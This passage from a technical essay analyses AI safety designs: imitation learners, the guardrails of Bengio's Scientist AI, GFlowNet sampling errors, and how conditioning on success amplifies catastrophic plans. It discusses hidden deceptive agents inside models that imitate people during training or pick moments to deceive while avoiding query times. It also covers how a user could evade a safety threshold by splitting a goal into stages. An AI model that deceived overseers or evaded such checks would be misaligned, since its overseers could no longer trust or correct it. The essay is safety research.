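Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view. In one, the AI researcher David Krueger argues that "achieve X optimally" is often simpler to describe than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator may learn the wrong rule from cases in which people happened to act optimally. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator must explain all its data, and that a model that predicts human choices in most contexts and optimal ones in a few would be oddly cumbersome.

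That cumbersome model is almost the same as the one in the 2024 theorem, and the two papers are consistent. In the earlier example, the model is 40 bits longer than a purely human one, so an imitator that we sample from would make the switch about once in a trillion times, while an optimizer allowed to diverge from the imitator by 28 nats could make it every time. The sampling risk stays bounded even though new events keep arriving, because the Kraft inequality implies that the 15 bits identifying the event cancel when we sum over all possible events. The total probability of a switch to this particular optimizer at any time in the imitator's life is therefore at most about 2^−25, or one in 34 million. If we also counted optimizers with other aims, the bits that specify the utility function would cancel too.

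Another of the six arguments concerns an agent hidden inside a neural network. The agent imitates people during training so that it can pursue its own aims later. Cohen and Hutter answer that throughout training the agent's only useful work is to approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work as well, so training should gradually remove the agent. They admit that their answer is not conclusive and depends on the network's architecture. They also point out that an imitator may have to work out a plan to predict a person who makes plans, but that working out a plan does not mean carrying it out.

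### Leaving unfamiliar situations to people

When an optimizer does use the imitator, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic version that asks for help when its plausible models of the humans make different predictions. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) introduced this idea. If the true model is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans do, so any KL limit relative to it is at least as strict as the same limit relative to the humans. Nobody yet knows how to approximate this imitator with a practical network, and using it would keep the agent from radically inhuman strategies that might be beneficial.

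*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives more precise guarantees for an agent that follows an ordinary learning algorithm but consults a mentor in unfamiliar situations. The agent's average shortfall in reward and the share of steps on which it asks for help both tend to zero, even when mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones, which a simplicity prior over all programs does not assume.

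Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the uncertainty about new events to make agents safer. Their agent has a simplicity prior over models of its environment rather than over human policies. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a reward of −L, where L is very large. For every model that fits the past, there is a longer one that agrees with it until some new event and then gives a reward of −L forever. Good experience before the event cannot refute the longer model.

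The agent's expected reward therefore drops sharply when a simple new event occurs. If permanent disaster has a probability of at least 2/(L + 1), the expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1) × 2/(L + 1) = −1. A trusted mentor takes over at that level. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing part of the agent will never be the first to trigger an event of K bits if L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a constant that depends on the programming language.

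The size of L makes this hard to use. If K + C is 60 bits, L must be about 10^18. The paper bounds the number of steps on which the agent hands over control for safety, but the bound is proportional to L, so with L this large it guarantees nothing over any realistic lifetime. The ideal agent also cannot be computed. It avoids good novelties, including any achievement beyond its mentors' abilities, as well as bad ones, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

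### From human policies to scientific theories

The argument behind the 2024 theorem applies to theories almost unchanged. It requires a prior that gives longer programs less probability, an event that has not yet occurred, and a class of programs that can include rules of the form "if this happens, then do that". After a simple new event, the posterior predictive must therefore give some probability to every outcome with a short description. Scientist AI's 2026 specification forbids mechanisms that first take effect on a certain date, but a single mechanism can have a branch that was never triggered in past data. For example, a theory might describe a drug as harmless unless a patient also takes a compound that nobody has yet combined with it.

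The consequences differ, however, because an optimizer can amplify the leftover probability that a policy gives a dangerous action, whereas a false theory with little weight hardly changes an average over theories. Unfamiliarity can even make a guardrail too cautious. If the guardrail blocks anything with more than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a theory that predicts catastrophe with certainty can trigger it even when that theory is up to about 19 bits longer than the harmless one, and such a theory may exist for many new experiments. Theories become open to the same danger as policies if an optimizer can search among sampled theories or plans for those that score well on a proxy.

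Cohen and Hutter's defence of imitation applies less well to scientific theories, because a more accurate theory may be more dangerous, whereas a better imitator of humans is also safer. Their point about cumbersome models does apply, since a theory needs extra text to depart from an honest one after a new event.

A human demonstrator can help the imitator in a new situation by showing it what a person would do, but no mentor can tell Scientist AI which theory is true before someone does the experiment. However, the mentor in Ebtekar and Cohen's design only needs to know a safe action. A scientist who doesn't know which of two theories is true can still decline to run an experiment that would be disastrous under one of them.

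## How rare but dangerous plans come to be sampled

A system can sample a catastrophic option with a tiny base probability even if no optimizer searches for it. The system may make a great many draws, or keep only the draws that achieve some goal.

### Many draws

If a catastrophic option has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent draws is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, the chance is about 10 per cent after 105,000 draws and 63 per cent after a million. A service with a million users makes that many draws if each user asks for one.

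A theory with low posterior weight barely changes the posterior predictive, no matter how many times it is queried, but a system that samples one theory and relies on it alone acts fully on whichever theory it draws. If only one theory, with a posterior weight of one in a million, predicts that an explosive mixture is harmless, such a system would approve the mixture about once in a million draws, with complete confidence. Deleu (2024) warns in *Generative Flow Networks* that choosing arbitrarily among models that fit the data equally well could lead to unsafe decisions, and therefore approximates the whole posterior.

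The risk also depends on how long the system keeps a theory. If it draws a new theory for each of a million decisions, it has a 63 per cent chance of using the dangerous theory at least once. If it draws one theory at the start and keeps it, the chance is one in a million, but it would then use the dangerous theory for every decision. The expected number of bad decisions is one in both cases. When a single bad decision is enough to cause a catastrophe, keeping one theory is therefore much safer, although the system will repeat that theory's ordinary mistakes.

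In practice, a system might average over a limited number of sampled theories. With 100 samples, the theory in the example appears in about one average in 10,000, where it counts for 1 per cent. Limited sampling can also omit a theory that correctly predicts some harm. If that theory is the only one to predict the harm and has a weight of one in a thousand, about 90 per cent of 100-sample averages will leave it out.

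Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to keep no memory between queries, so that identical queries get identical answers and repeating a question doesn't produce a new draw. But a sampler of theories or experiments is useful because its draws vary. In *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) prefer a varied set of candidates to a single best one because rewards are imperfect. A molecule chosen only for how well it binds to its target protein may also bind to many others and be toxic. Variety helps when a laboratory tests every candidate before anyone takes it, but offers much less protection when each draw takes effect immediately.

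### Keeping only the plans that succeed

One way to find a plan that achieves a goal is to draw plans from a base distribution and try each in an accurate simulator until one succeeds. The successful plan is a draw from the base distribution conditioned on success. Each plan is selected with probability proportional to its base probability times its chance of success, so this is proportional sampling with the chance of success as the score.

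Let b be the base rate of success, the chance that a plan drawn from the base distribution achieves the goal. Conditioning on success makes a plan that always succeeds 1/b times as likely, which is the largest possible amplification. It is equivalent to drawing plans until one succeeds and showing the user only that one, which takes 1/b draws on average. A trained network that samples successful plans directly avoids the failed draws, but it amplifies rare plans just as much.

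Suppose that one plan in a million is catastrophic and always achieves the goal, while the other plans succeed one time in 100,000. Out of every million draws, about one success comes from a catastrophic plan and ten from ordinary plans. Catastrophic plans therefore make up one in a million of all plans but 1/11, or about 9 per cent, of the successful ones. The table varies only how difficult the goal is for ordinary plans.

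| Chance that an ordinary plan succeeds | Amplification factor for catastrophic plans | Catastrophic share after conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 91,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 990,000 | 99% |

Harder goals are more dangerous when drastic measures still work after ordinary ones have stopped working. Conditioning on success multiplies the odds of a catastrophic plan by the ratio of its chance of success to an ordinary plan's, so a goal that is equally hard to achieve with either plan leaves the odds unchanged. Seizing control of a government would do little to help someone prove a theorem, but it might be the most reliable way to end all crime within a year.

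The figure of 9 per cent can also understate the danger. If one ordinary plan in 100,000 is sound and always works, conditioning finds the sound plans, and ten draws out of eleven are useful. But if every ordinary plan is a gamble with a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, conditioning selects plans that were lucky in the simulator, and their luck does not carry over to the real world. Ten draws out of eleven will then almost certainly fail, and about 99.99 per cent of the plans that achieve the goal will be catastrophic. An operator who kept requesting and trying plans until one worked would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, after about eleven requests on average.

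A quantilizer that keeps the top thousandth of the same plans would hold the catastrophic share to 0.1 per cent in every row of the table. If ordinary plans are gambles, it will nearly always fail at a hard goal, and most of its rare successes will still be catastrophic. Its limit on how much it can raise a plan's probability prevents catastrophes mainly by making the system succeed less often.

### Requests for unusually good answers

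*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in systems that predict text. If someone gives such a system the opening of an excellent research paper, its prediction of the rest depends on who could have written such a paper. Similarly, an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990 would most likely have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game had almost certainly come from a machine.

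Hubinger and colleagues consider asking a model for a complete solution, dated one year ahead, to the problem of making AI share human aims. They worry that the most probable author of such a text might be a deceptive AI that wrote it to manipulate its readers. Such an author may be improbable, but a human solution within a year is also very improbable, and conditioning on the request leaves only the relative probabilities of the explanations that fit it. On their account, the danger begins when a request goes beyond what people would probably produce. The training data need not contain any text by a deceptive AI, because a good predictor can infer that one might exist. Even a rough guess at what it would write could be harmful.

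They support the argument with an example in which GPT-3.5, an early language model, finished a short essay about AI by crediting it to "an AI writer". They concede that the model's later training may have encouraged this answer. The example also gives no estimate of how often a request for excellent work would lead to a hostile machine author.

A text predictor can condition only on signs of success. A title that promises the definitive textbook on AI alignment, for example, could belong to an April Fools' joke. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding further signs, such as detailed technical reviews and the text's presence online on several different days. These make a joke less likely but do less to rule out a skilled deceiver. Each added sign also lowers the base rate, which allows more amplification. Scientist AI labels claims separately from facts, so it could in principle condition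 on whether a plan works. This would exclude faked successes, but not catastrophic plans that achieve the goal.

### Plans from Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues worry in their 2025 paper that sampling high-probability plans could mimic reward maximization even without a reward function. Conditioning on success explains how this could happen. If only one kind of plan has a good chance of success, nearly every draw will be of that kind, as it would be for a maximizer.

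The result also depends on the probabilities the system gives to plans before it considers the goal. If these reflect what human planners would propose, catastrophic plans start out as rare as they are among human proposals. If they depend on description length, a plan with drastic effects but a short description may start with a much higher probability.

Developers sometimes deliberately make the selection favor high-reward outputs more strongly. *f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) gives the target distribution for training by reward under a KL penalty, the limit on divergence that Cohen and colleagues studied. Each output's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. A smaller β gives the reward more influence.

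GFlowNets, the networks that would sample Scientist AI's theories, are often trained with the reward raised to a power. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (Shen, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) reports typical powers of 3 to 10. In the second row of the table, conditioning on success gives catastrophic plans a share of 0.1 per cent. Cubing the chance of success in the score raises that share to 99.9 per cent. Bengio and colleagues note that adjusting this kind of setting can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer.

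One of their safeguards would limit the amplification, although they propose it for a different reason. They suggest rejecting questions whose premise has a probability below a small threshold, because the calculated answer can be unstable and open to loopholes when the premise is extremely improbable. When the request is for a plan, the premise is that the goal is achieved, and its probability is the base rate b. Rejecting every request with b below one in a thousand keeps the amplification factor to at most 1,000, the same limit as for a quantilizer with q at one in a thousand. The system would then refuse the request in the main example, where b is 11 in a million.

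A user could evade the threshold by dividing a goal into stages. If each of five stages has a one-in-ten chance of success, given the previous ones, the chance that all five succeed is one in 100,000, but each request would pass. The threshold would also exclude many of the goals people most need help with, such as finding a cure that ordinary research plans almost never find.

Another safeguard is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This prevents self-fulfilling predictions, but it does not change how much more often a catastrophic plan succeeds than an ordinary one.

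### Experiments from Scientist AI

The proposed experiment generator would use a different score, the information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which theory is true, measured in bits. The system would repeatedly sample a candidate experiment, then a theory from the posterior, and then an outcome that the theory predicts for that experiment. A neural network would learn to estimate the information gain from these sampled outcomes. A GFlowNet would then learn from the estimates which experiments to propose, and people would carry out or simulate them.

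In the earlier drug example, theory A predicted no harm, while B and C predicted that the drug would harm half of all patients, either within a week or later. After the first three patients, 0.96 bits of uncertainty remain about which theory is true. Treating one more patient and watching for a month gains 0.37 bits on average, while treating 20 patients gains nearly all 0.96 bits. If the generator samples in proportion to information gain, it is about 2.6 times as likely to propose a given 20-patient trial as a given one-patient trial. The larger trial would harm about ten people if B or C were true.

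A factor of 2.6 is small, and information gain cannot exceed the existing uncertainty. The base distribution is a greater concern. A GFlowNet rewarded only for information gain gives equal probability to all experiments with equal gain, including those that no scientist would consider. If each proposal specifies which patients to enroll, there are 100 ways to choose one patient from 100 but about 5 × 10^20 ways to choose 20, so the generator would almost never propose the one-patient trial.

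This base distribution has no human track record, and how much of it is catastrophic depends partly on how designers choose to represent experiments. Besides the guardrail over the generator, Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting what an experiment may include, to rule out those that tamper with the source of the information.

### How accurately GFlowNets sample

These calculations assume a perfect sampler. A GFlowNet builds each object step by step, treating probability as a flow from an empty starting point through a branching network to the finished objects. Training reduces a loss that measures the mismatch between the flow arriving from the start and the flow that the rewards require. If the loss is zero everywhere, the GFlowNet samples objects exactly in proportion to their reward. But for large problems, training can visit only a tiny part of the branching network.

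Shen and colleagues tested GFlowNets on tasks small enough for an exact comparison. One task used about a million short DNA strings, each rewarded for how strongly it binds a yeast protein. The average reward of the standard method's samples was only 78 per cent of the correct value. In a task with 65,536 strings, it was 98 per cent after 800,000 training samples, about 12 per possible string. The networks sampled low-reward objects too often. In an earlier molecule task that Shen and colleagues cite, the logarithm of the sampling probability rose by only 0.58 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the reward.

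This error makes the distribution too flat, which lowers the probability of the highest-scoring plans but also raises the probability of theories that are rare under the posterior. Suppose a theory with a hidden agent is 20 bits longer than an honest theory that fits equally well. Exact sampling would draw it about a million times less often than the honest theory, but sampling with a slope of 0.58 would draw it only about 3,000 times less often. The slope comes from one molecule task and may not hold for theories or for such rare events.

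A trained network can also miss whole regions of high probability. Fawkes and Hartford show that when a network trains on its own samples, the usual squared loss steers it toward a few high-probability regions instead of covering them all. *Beyond Squared Error* (2024) finds that this loss favours high reward over variety, and *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) reports that training can concentrate probability on regions that are easy to reach. These results are compatible with those of Shen and colleagues, since a network can miss some of the best objects while drawing too many poor ones.

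If the network misses a region of theories, it samples no dangerous theories from that region, but the region's probability goes to the regions it did find. If the missed region contains honest theories with 90 per cent of the posterior, a dangerous theory elsewhere becomes up to ten times as probable. The missed theories may also be the ones that would have predicted the harm.

Several methods improve coverage. Fawkes and Hartford propose training losses that cover more regions, and Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, train a second GFlowNet to search for high-reward objects that the first has missed. Bengio and colleagues would give Scientist AI all existing human theories to evaluate, so that it would miss only theories nobody has proposed. Better coverage restores missing warnings, but it could also lead a generator of plans to find dangerous plans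 with high scores.

A small error in an early step can greatly change the probability of a rare object. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) calculate how far excess flow can distort the resulting distribution. Suppose that a million objects should be equally likely, and that extra flow equal to 1 per cent of the total enters one of the first branches. In the worst case, all of it reaches a single object, whose probability rises from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

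More training cannot always correct such errors. Da Silva and colleagues show that a common type of network for building graphs cannot tell certain steps apart. In one test, the network should have drawn one graph 10 per cent of the time and another 90 per cent, but it could only draw them equally often, so the first came up five times as often as it should have. Giving the network information about the graph that each step would produce solved the problem in that test.

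Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove that a small loss implies accurate sampling, provided that training covers the places where the two flows disagree. They bound the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the network's distribution and the target. For a common loss that compares whole paths through the network, with ideal coverage and an average loss of one in a million, the bound is about 0.003 nats. Even then, an event with a target probability of one in a million could occur about once in 2,200 draws. If training visits the crucial paths a million times less often than ideal coverage requires, the bound rises to about 3 nats and excludes very little, and if training never visits them, the divergence has no limit. *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets* proves a related bound.

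The usual tests can miss these errors. One popular measure expresses the average reward of a network's samples as a percentage of the correct average, capped at 100 per cent. da Silva and colleagues applied it to modified GFlowNets that provably sample from the wrong distribution, and these scored 100 per cent on every task. A standard GFlowNet that sampled more accurately scored between 81 and 97 per cent. The measure therefore cannot detect a network that samples the highest-reward objects too often, which is the more dangerous error when catastrophic plans have the highest rewards.

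*GFlowState* (2026) describes another common test, which measures the correlation between the logarithms of sampling probability and reward across a reference set of objects. A network with a slope of 0.58 can still have a perfect correlation. Da Silva and colleagues propose comparing probabilities within small groups of objects instead, and their measure closely followed the true average error on two tasks. But an average error that looks small can still be too large when the concern is rare catastrophes. If that error allows any event's probability to be off by one in 10,000, a plan that should have a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled could be about a hundred times as likely as it should be.

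## Filtering samples by the harm that plausible theories predict

A sampler that proposes too many catastrophic plans can still be useful if a filter removes nearly all of them before anyone acts. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues is such a filter. It estimates the probability of harm given a proposed action and its circumstances, and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Harm is an event specified in advance, and every theory assigns it a probability.

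The posterior predictive, which is the natural estimate of risk, can understate it, as it did in the drug example. In the committee described earlier, one member has the right theory, so the highest risk any member predicts is at least as high as the true risk. The guardrail therefore uses the risk estimate from the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. In the drug example, a guardrail that counts theory C as plausible would put the risk at 50 per cent and block the drug.

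### The bound for independent data

The simpler theorem assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same unchanging process. The list of theories may be infinite, but no two can make identical predictions, and the list must include the true theory with a positive prior. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts and picks the theory with the highest product. It then uses that theory's harm probability without discounting it for a low posterior. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, this harm probability is never below the true one.

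The proof relies on the true theory eventually having a higher posterior than any rival. The guardrail picks the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, any rival that predicts less harm has a lower product, so the guardrail will not pick it.

The prior weight of the true theory affects only how long this takes. If a rival starts 100 bits ahead and the true theory gains an average of 0.01 bits per observation, it needs about 10,000 observations to catch up. Until then the guardrail can be badly wrong. For example, if a theory with 90 per cent of the posterior predicts a 5 per cent risk of harm, and the true theory has 4 per cent of the posterior and predicts certain harm, the products are 0.045 and 0.04. The guardrail would therefore use the first theory's estimate and put the risk at 5 per cent.

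It can also be far too cautious. If the leading theory predicts a risk of exactly zero, the product of its posterior and that risk is zero, so a theory with a posterior of one in a billion can determine the estimate.

### The bound for dependent data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. The posterior of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior. If the true theory generates the data, the expected value of the reciprocal of its posterior never rises from one observation to the next. By Ville's inequality, the chance that this reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

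The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. As long as it does, the highest harm probability predicted by any theory in the set is at least the true harm probability.

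A true theory of L bits has a prior of about 2^−L, so α must shrink exponentially with L. The table uses a δ of 1 per cent. Its last column considers a false theory that fits the data as well as the true one but predicts that a harmless action will be catastrophic. The column shows how many bits longer than the true theory the false one can be and still block the action, when the true theory has nearly all of the posterior.

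| Length of the true theory | α must be below about | Extra bits a false alarm can have |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10^−5 | 16 |
| 30 bits | 10^−11 | 36 |
| 100 bits | 10^−32 | 106 |
| 1,000 bits | 10^−303 | 1,006 |

In the last row, a false theory can be twice as long as the true one and still block an action. A clause that predicts disaster from one specific experiment takes far fewer than 1,000 bits, so a guardrail with this guarantee would block almost every new experiment. Bengio and colleagues list limiting overcaution as an open problem.

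One remedy is to apply the theorem only after an initial period of learning, using the posterior at that time in place of the prior. If the true theory has reached a posterior of one half, α need only be below 0.005, and false alarms with eight or more extra bits no longer block samples. But designers would have to know that the true theory had reached that posterior.

A weaker version of the bound needs no ranking. It is the largest product of posterior and harm probability, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. In the drug example, if C is true and δ is 10 per cent, the upper limit is 670 per cent, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent.

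### An experiment with exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has a random subset of ten possible features, and its average payout is the number of its features that are on a hidden list. Payouts vary around this average with a variance of 1. The agent knows each lever's features but not the list, and starts with equal priors on all 1,024 possible lists. It tends to pull levers with high expected payouts and updates its beliefs after each pull.

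The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at the expected average payout of the best lever, so the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail refuses every lever. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails at several thresholds for acceptable risk.

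| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Knows the true theory | Almost no explosions at strict thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% |
| Uses the posterior predictive | No explosions at strict thresholds, frequent ones at looser thresholds |
| Dependent-data bound, α near 0 | Refuses almost all actions, with few explosions and little reward |
| Dependent-data bound, middling α | Similar to the posterior predictive, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
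| Dependent-data bound, α near 1 | Rarely refuses, with frequent explosions |
| Independent-data bound | About as cautious as the dependent-data bound with a low α |

A 10 per cent threshold is unsafe even with perfect knowledge, because 25 pulls that each carry a 10 per cent risk cause an explosion in 93 per cent of episodes. The experiment measured the reward lost to caution and did not separately count how often the guardrail blocked safe levers. But a guardrail that blocks almost every lever must also block most of the safe ones.

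The theorem also gives little support to the settings that worked tolerably, because each theory has a prior of 1/1,024 and the guarantee is vacuous once α exceeds about 0.001. In a separate test without refusals, the guardrail's estimate was at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees when α was large. But for levers with a true risk of 50 per cent, large values of α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall record came from the less dangerous levers, where an underestimate would have mattered least.

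### The filter as a change of base distribution

Filtering conditions the base distribution on a sample passing the filter. Suppose that 9 per cent of sampled plans are catastrophic, as in the earlier example of conditioning on success, and that the filter passes 1 per cent of these and 90 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 plans, the filter passes 90 of the 9,000 catastrophic ones and 81,900 of the other 91,000. The catastrophic share falls to 90 out of 81,990, or about 0.1 per cent.

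The filter divided the odds of a catastrophic plan by 90, which under a simplicity prior is equivalent to adding 6.5 bits to the description of every catastrophic plan. This reduction is useful but small next to the differences of 20 or 100 bits that can separate honest theories from dangerous ones.

Much depends on what the system does after a refusal. It can stop, or it can draw again until a plan passes.

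| Catastrophic share of proposals | Catastrophic share if it draws until one passes | Chance of catastrophe if it stops at the first refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 52% | 0.99% |
| 100% | 100% | 1% |

Stopping limits the risk per request to 1 per cent, whatever the sampler proposes. Drawing again has no such limit, because the system keeps drawing until a proposal passes the filter. Its amplification factor is at most 1 divided by the share of proposals that pass, which is 1.2 in the first row but can reach 1,000 if the filter passes one proposal in a thousand. Unlimited retries with an overcautious filter can therefore make the system much more likely to deliver harmful proposals that the filter wrongly passes.

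The filtered distribution is still a poor base for a quantilizer. With q at one in a thousand, if 0.1 per cent of the filtered plans are catastrophic, every plan the quantilizer chooses could be catastrophic. Keeping the risk to one in a million would require that no more than one in a billion filtered plans be catastrophic, so the filter could pass only about one of every 110 million catastrophic plans it receives.

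A miss rate of 1 per cent on ordinary samples is also weak evidence of how often the filter would miss harmful plans from an optimizer, which may learn what the filter overlooks. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to ensure that an agent has not found such loopholes in the risk estimate.

### One posterior for both sampler and filter

A second filter with the same error rates would reduce the catastrophic share from 0.11 per cent to about 0.001 per cent if its mistakes were independent of the first filter's. If both filters used the same posterior in the same way, they would make the same mistakes and the second would remove nothing.

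The same problem arises between a filter and the sampler it checks. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* proposes using one network both to suggest actions and to look for theories under which those actions would do harm. Bengio points out that a theory missing from the network's posterior is missing from both tasks.

Suppose that one ninth of the catastrophic plans, or 1 per cent of all plans, cause harm that only a missing theory could have predicted. The filter treats these plans as harmless and passes 90 per cent of them. The catastrophic share after filtering is then about 1.2 per cent instead of 0.11 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from the harm that the network cannot predict. If the sampler already avoids every harm it can predict, the only catastrophic plans it proposes are those with unpredicted harm. The filter passes these at the same rate as harmless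 plans, so it does not reduce the catastrophic share.

Consulting the most pessimistic theory does not help when the theory that predicts the harm is missing. Bengio considers missing theories much more serious than spurious ones, which mostly make the system refuse too often. Missing theories are also hard to discover in training, because a network rarely samples what it considers improbable. Supplying all human theories, as he proposes, would not cover hazards that nobody has thought of. A separately trained filter might miss different theories, but two networks trained on the same scientific literature could easily miss many of the same ones.

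Even a theory that the network does represent can be hard to find. If one theory in a million predicts harm, it takes about three million draws from the posterior to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Bengio suggests sampling theories on the assumption that the action has caused harm. If all the other theories rule the harm out, every such draw produces the one that predicts it. Conditioning made catastrophic plans common in the sampler, but here it makes theories that predict harm easy to find. A mathematical proof that no sufficiently plausible theory predicts harm would be better still. Bengio's collaborator David Dalrymple proposes this approach.

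### Which dangerous draws a filter can catch

A harm filter is best at catching harmful plans and experiments, because the theories predict what happens if someone carries them out. For example, it can catch an experiment that releases a pathogen if even one plausible theory predicts an epidemic. To catch a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless, the filter has to assess the whole plan.

Bengio and colleagues designed the cautious bound for cases where some theories understate a harm. Because the bound uses the maximum predicted harm rather than the average, a mistaken theory cannot pull it below the true theory's prediction while the true theory remains in the plausible set.

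The same reasoning limits what a theory with a hidden agent can do. Such a theory may hold 99.9 per cent of the posterior and falsely rate a project as safe, but an accurate theory with the remaining 0.1 per cent can still block the project if α is small enough. However, the hidden agent could still raise false alarms. It could predict disaster from every project that threatened its aims, and a guardrail that uses only the worst prediction would block them all. This is dangerous when refusing an action, such as distributing a vaccine or shutting down a faulty machine, also does harm.

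A related problem is tampering with the record of harm. One theory may define harm as the harm that actually happens, and another as the harm that instruments record. While the instruments work, no observation can distinguish the two theories. Bengio and colleagues show that if α is small enough, both theories very probably stay in the plausible set until the first recording failure. If the correct theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

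True theories that enable mass harm are the hardest to filter, because the filter must predict what readers will do with a theory that may itself be beyond dispute. If each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of enabling an attack, a filter that rejects only answers with a risk above one in 100,000 lets them all through, and the risk adds up over many answers. Someone could also gather the necessary facts by asking many individually harmless questions.

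In their 2026 safety argument, Bengio and colleagues put a guardrail around the Predictor and assume that it is adequate.

### Acting on agreement and otherwise asking a human

A system that refuses an action still has to do something else. Cohen and colleagues (2022) let a human choose when the leading theories disagree. Their theories are models of how a human demonstrator acts. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any model in its plausible set assigns. These minimums may add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the human with probability equal to the remainder. The guardrail's plausible set comes from this design.

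Suppose one leading model gives the human a 60 per cent chance of turning left and a 40 per cent chance of turning right, while another gives 20 and 80 per cent. The imitator turns left with probability 20 per cent, turns right with probability 40 per cent, and asks the human in the remaining 40 per cent of cases.

If the true model is in the set, the imitator's own probability of an action is at most the human's. When the imitator asks the human, the human chooses as usual. The total probability of any action in a single decision is therefore at most twice the human's. This factor of 2 compares well with a quantilizer's 1/q, but it compounds across decisions and could reach about a trillion over 40 decisions with frequent disagreement.

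Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event is unlikely enough when the human acts, it stays unlikely when the imitator acts, provided that the true model stays in the set and the environment does not react to who chose an action. Their bound falls very slowly as the event becomes rarer. For a single choice between two actions, with a prior of one half on the true model and an α of 0.005, the bound drops below 100 per cent only for events that the human would cause with a probability of less than about 10^−428.

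They also bound the query probabilities. If w is the prior of the true model and A is the number of actions, the expected sum of the cubes of all the query probabilities is at most A × α^−3 × (24/w + 12). Because this sum is finite, the probability of querying tends to zero. But α must be smaller than w, so the bound grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, and making the true model ten bits longer multiplies the bound by about a trillion.

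In their toy experiment, the imitator learns to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agent. Each client has four preferences, and each preference has three possible strengths, which gives 531,441 models. With α set to 10^−14, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation on three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4 per cent of the decisions. The theorem's bound for these settings is about 2 × 10^50, which is far too loose to predict such a modest number of requests.

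### The number of queries when theories contain hidden agents

Hidden agents could force the imitator to query the human far more often. When Cohen presented the imitator in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), Paul Christiano objected that deceptive models might predict the human perfectly except at a few chosen moments. Each query would expose only the models that deceived at that moment. If a great many deceptive models had more weight than the true one and each chose a different moment, the imitator would need a great many queries.

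Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule for the simple case of two actions and deterministic models. It assumes that the total prior of all deceptive models is at most ε and that the prior of the true model is at least δ. The system takes an action only if the surviving models that favour it outweigh those that favour the alternative by more than ε, so the deceptive models cannot decide the outcome. Christiano accepted that this settled how the number of queries behaves in the simple case, but he thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2^100 or more, which would make the method unworkable.

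This ratio, the relative weight of dangerous and honest theories, also determines how often a sampler draws a dangerous one. Asking for help can stop the sampler from acting on a dangerous theory, but the burden of asking rises with the weight of such theories.

Cohen expected the ratio to be small. He argued that a deceptive model has to work out the truth and also decide when to deceive, so the part that works out the truth should itself be a simpler model. Christiano answered, in line with his argument about agents inside short programs, that a part need not be simpler to describe than the whole. Cohen also replied, more practically, that deceptive models would tend to deceive at the same important moments, so a single query could expose many of them. Christiano doubted this, because a competent deceiver would avoid the moments when the system was most likely to make a query. He also warned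 that waiting for an answer may not be safe if all the trustworthy systems stop at once.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that in general a learner must either ask a mentor for help constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. But if an ordinary learning algorithm could learn the mentor's kind of policy, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor can tend to zero. The later agent of Ebtekar and Cohen also starts periods of mentor control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, which is 1 per cent at the millionth step.

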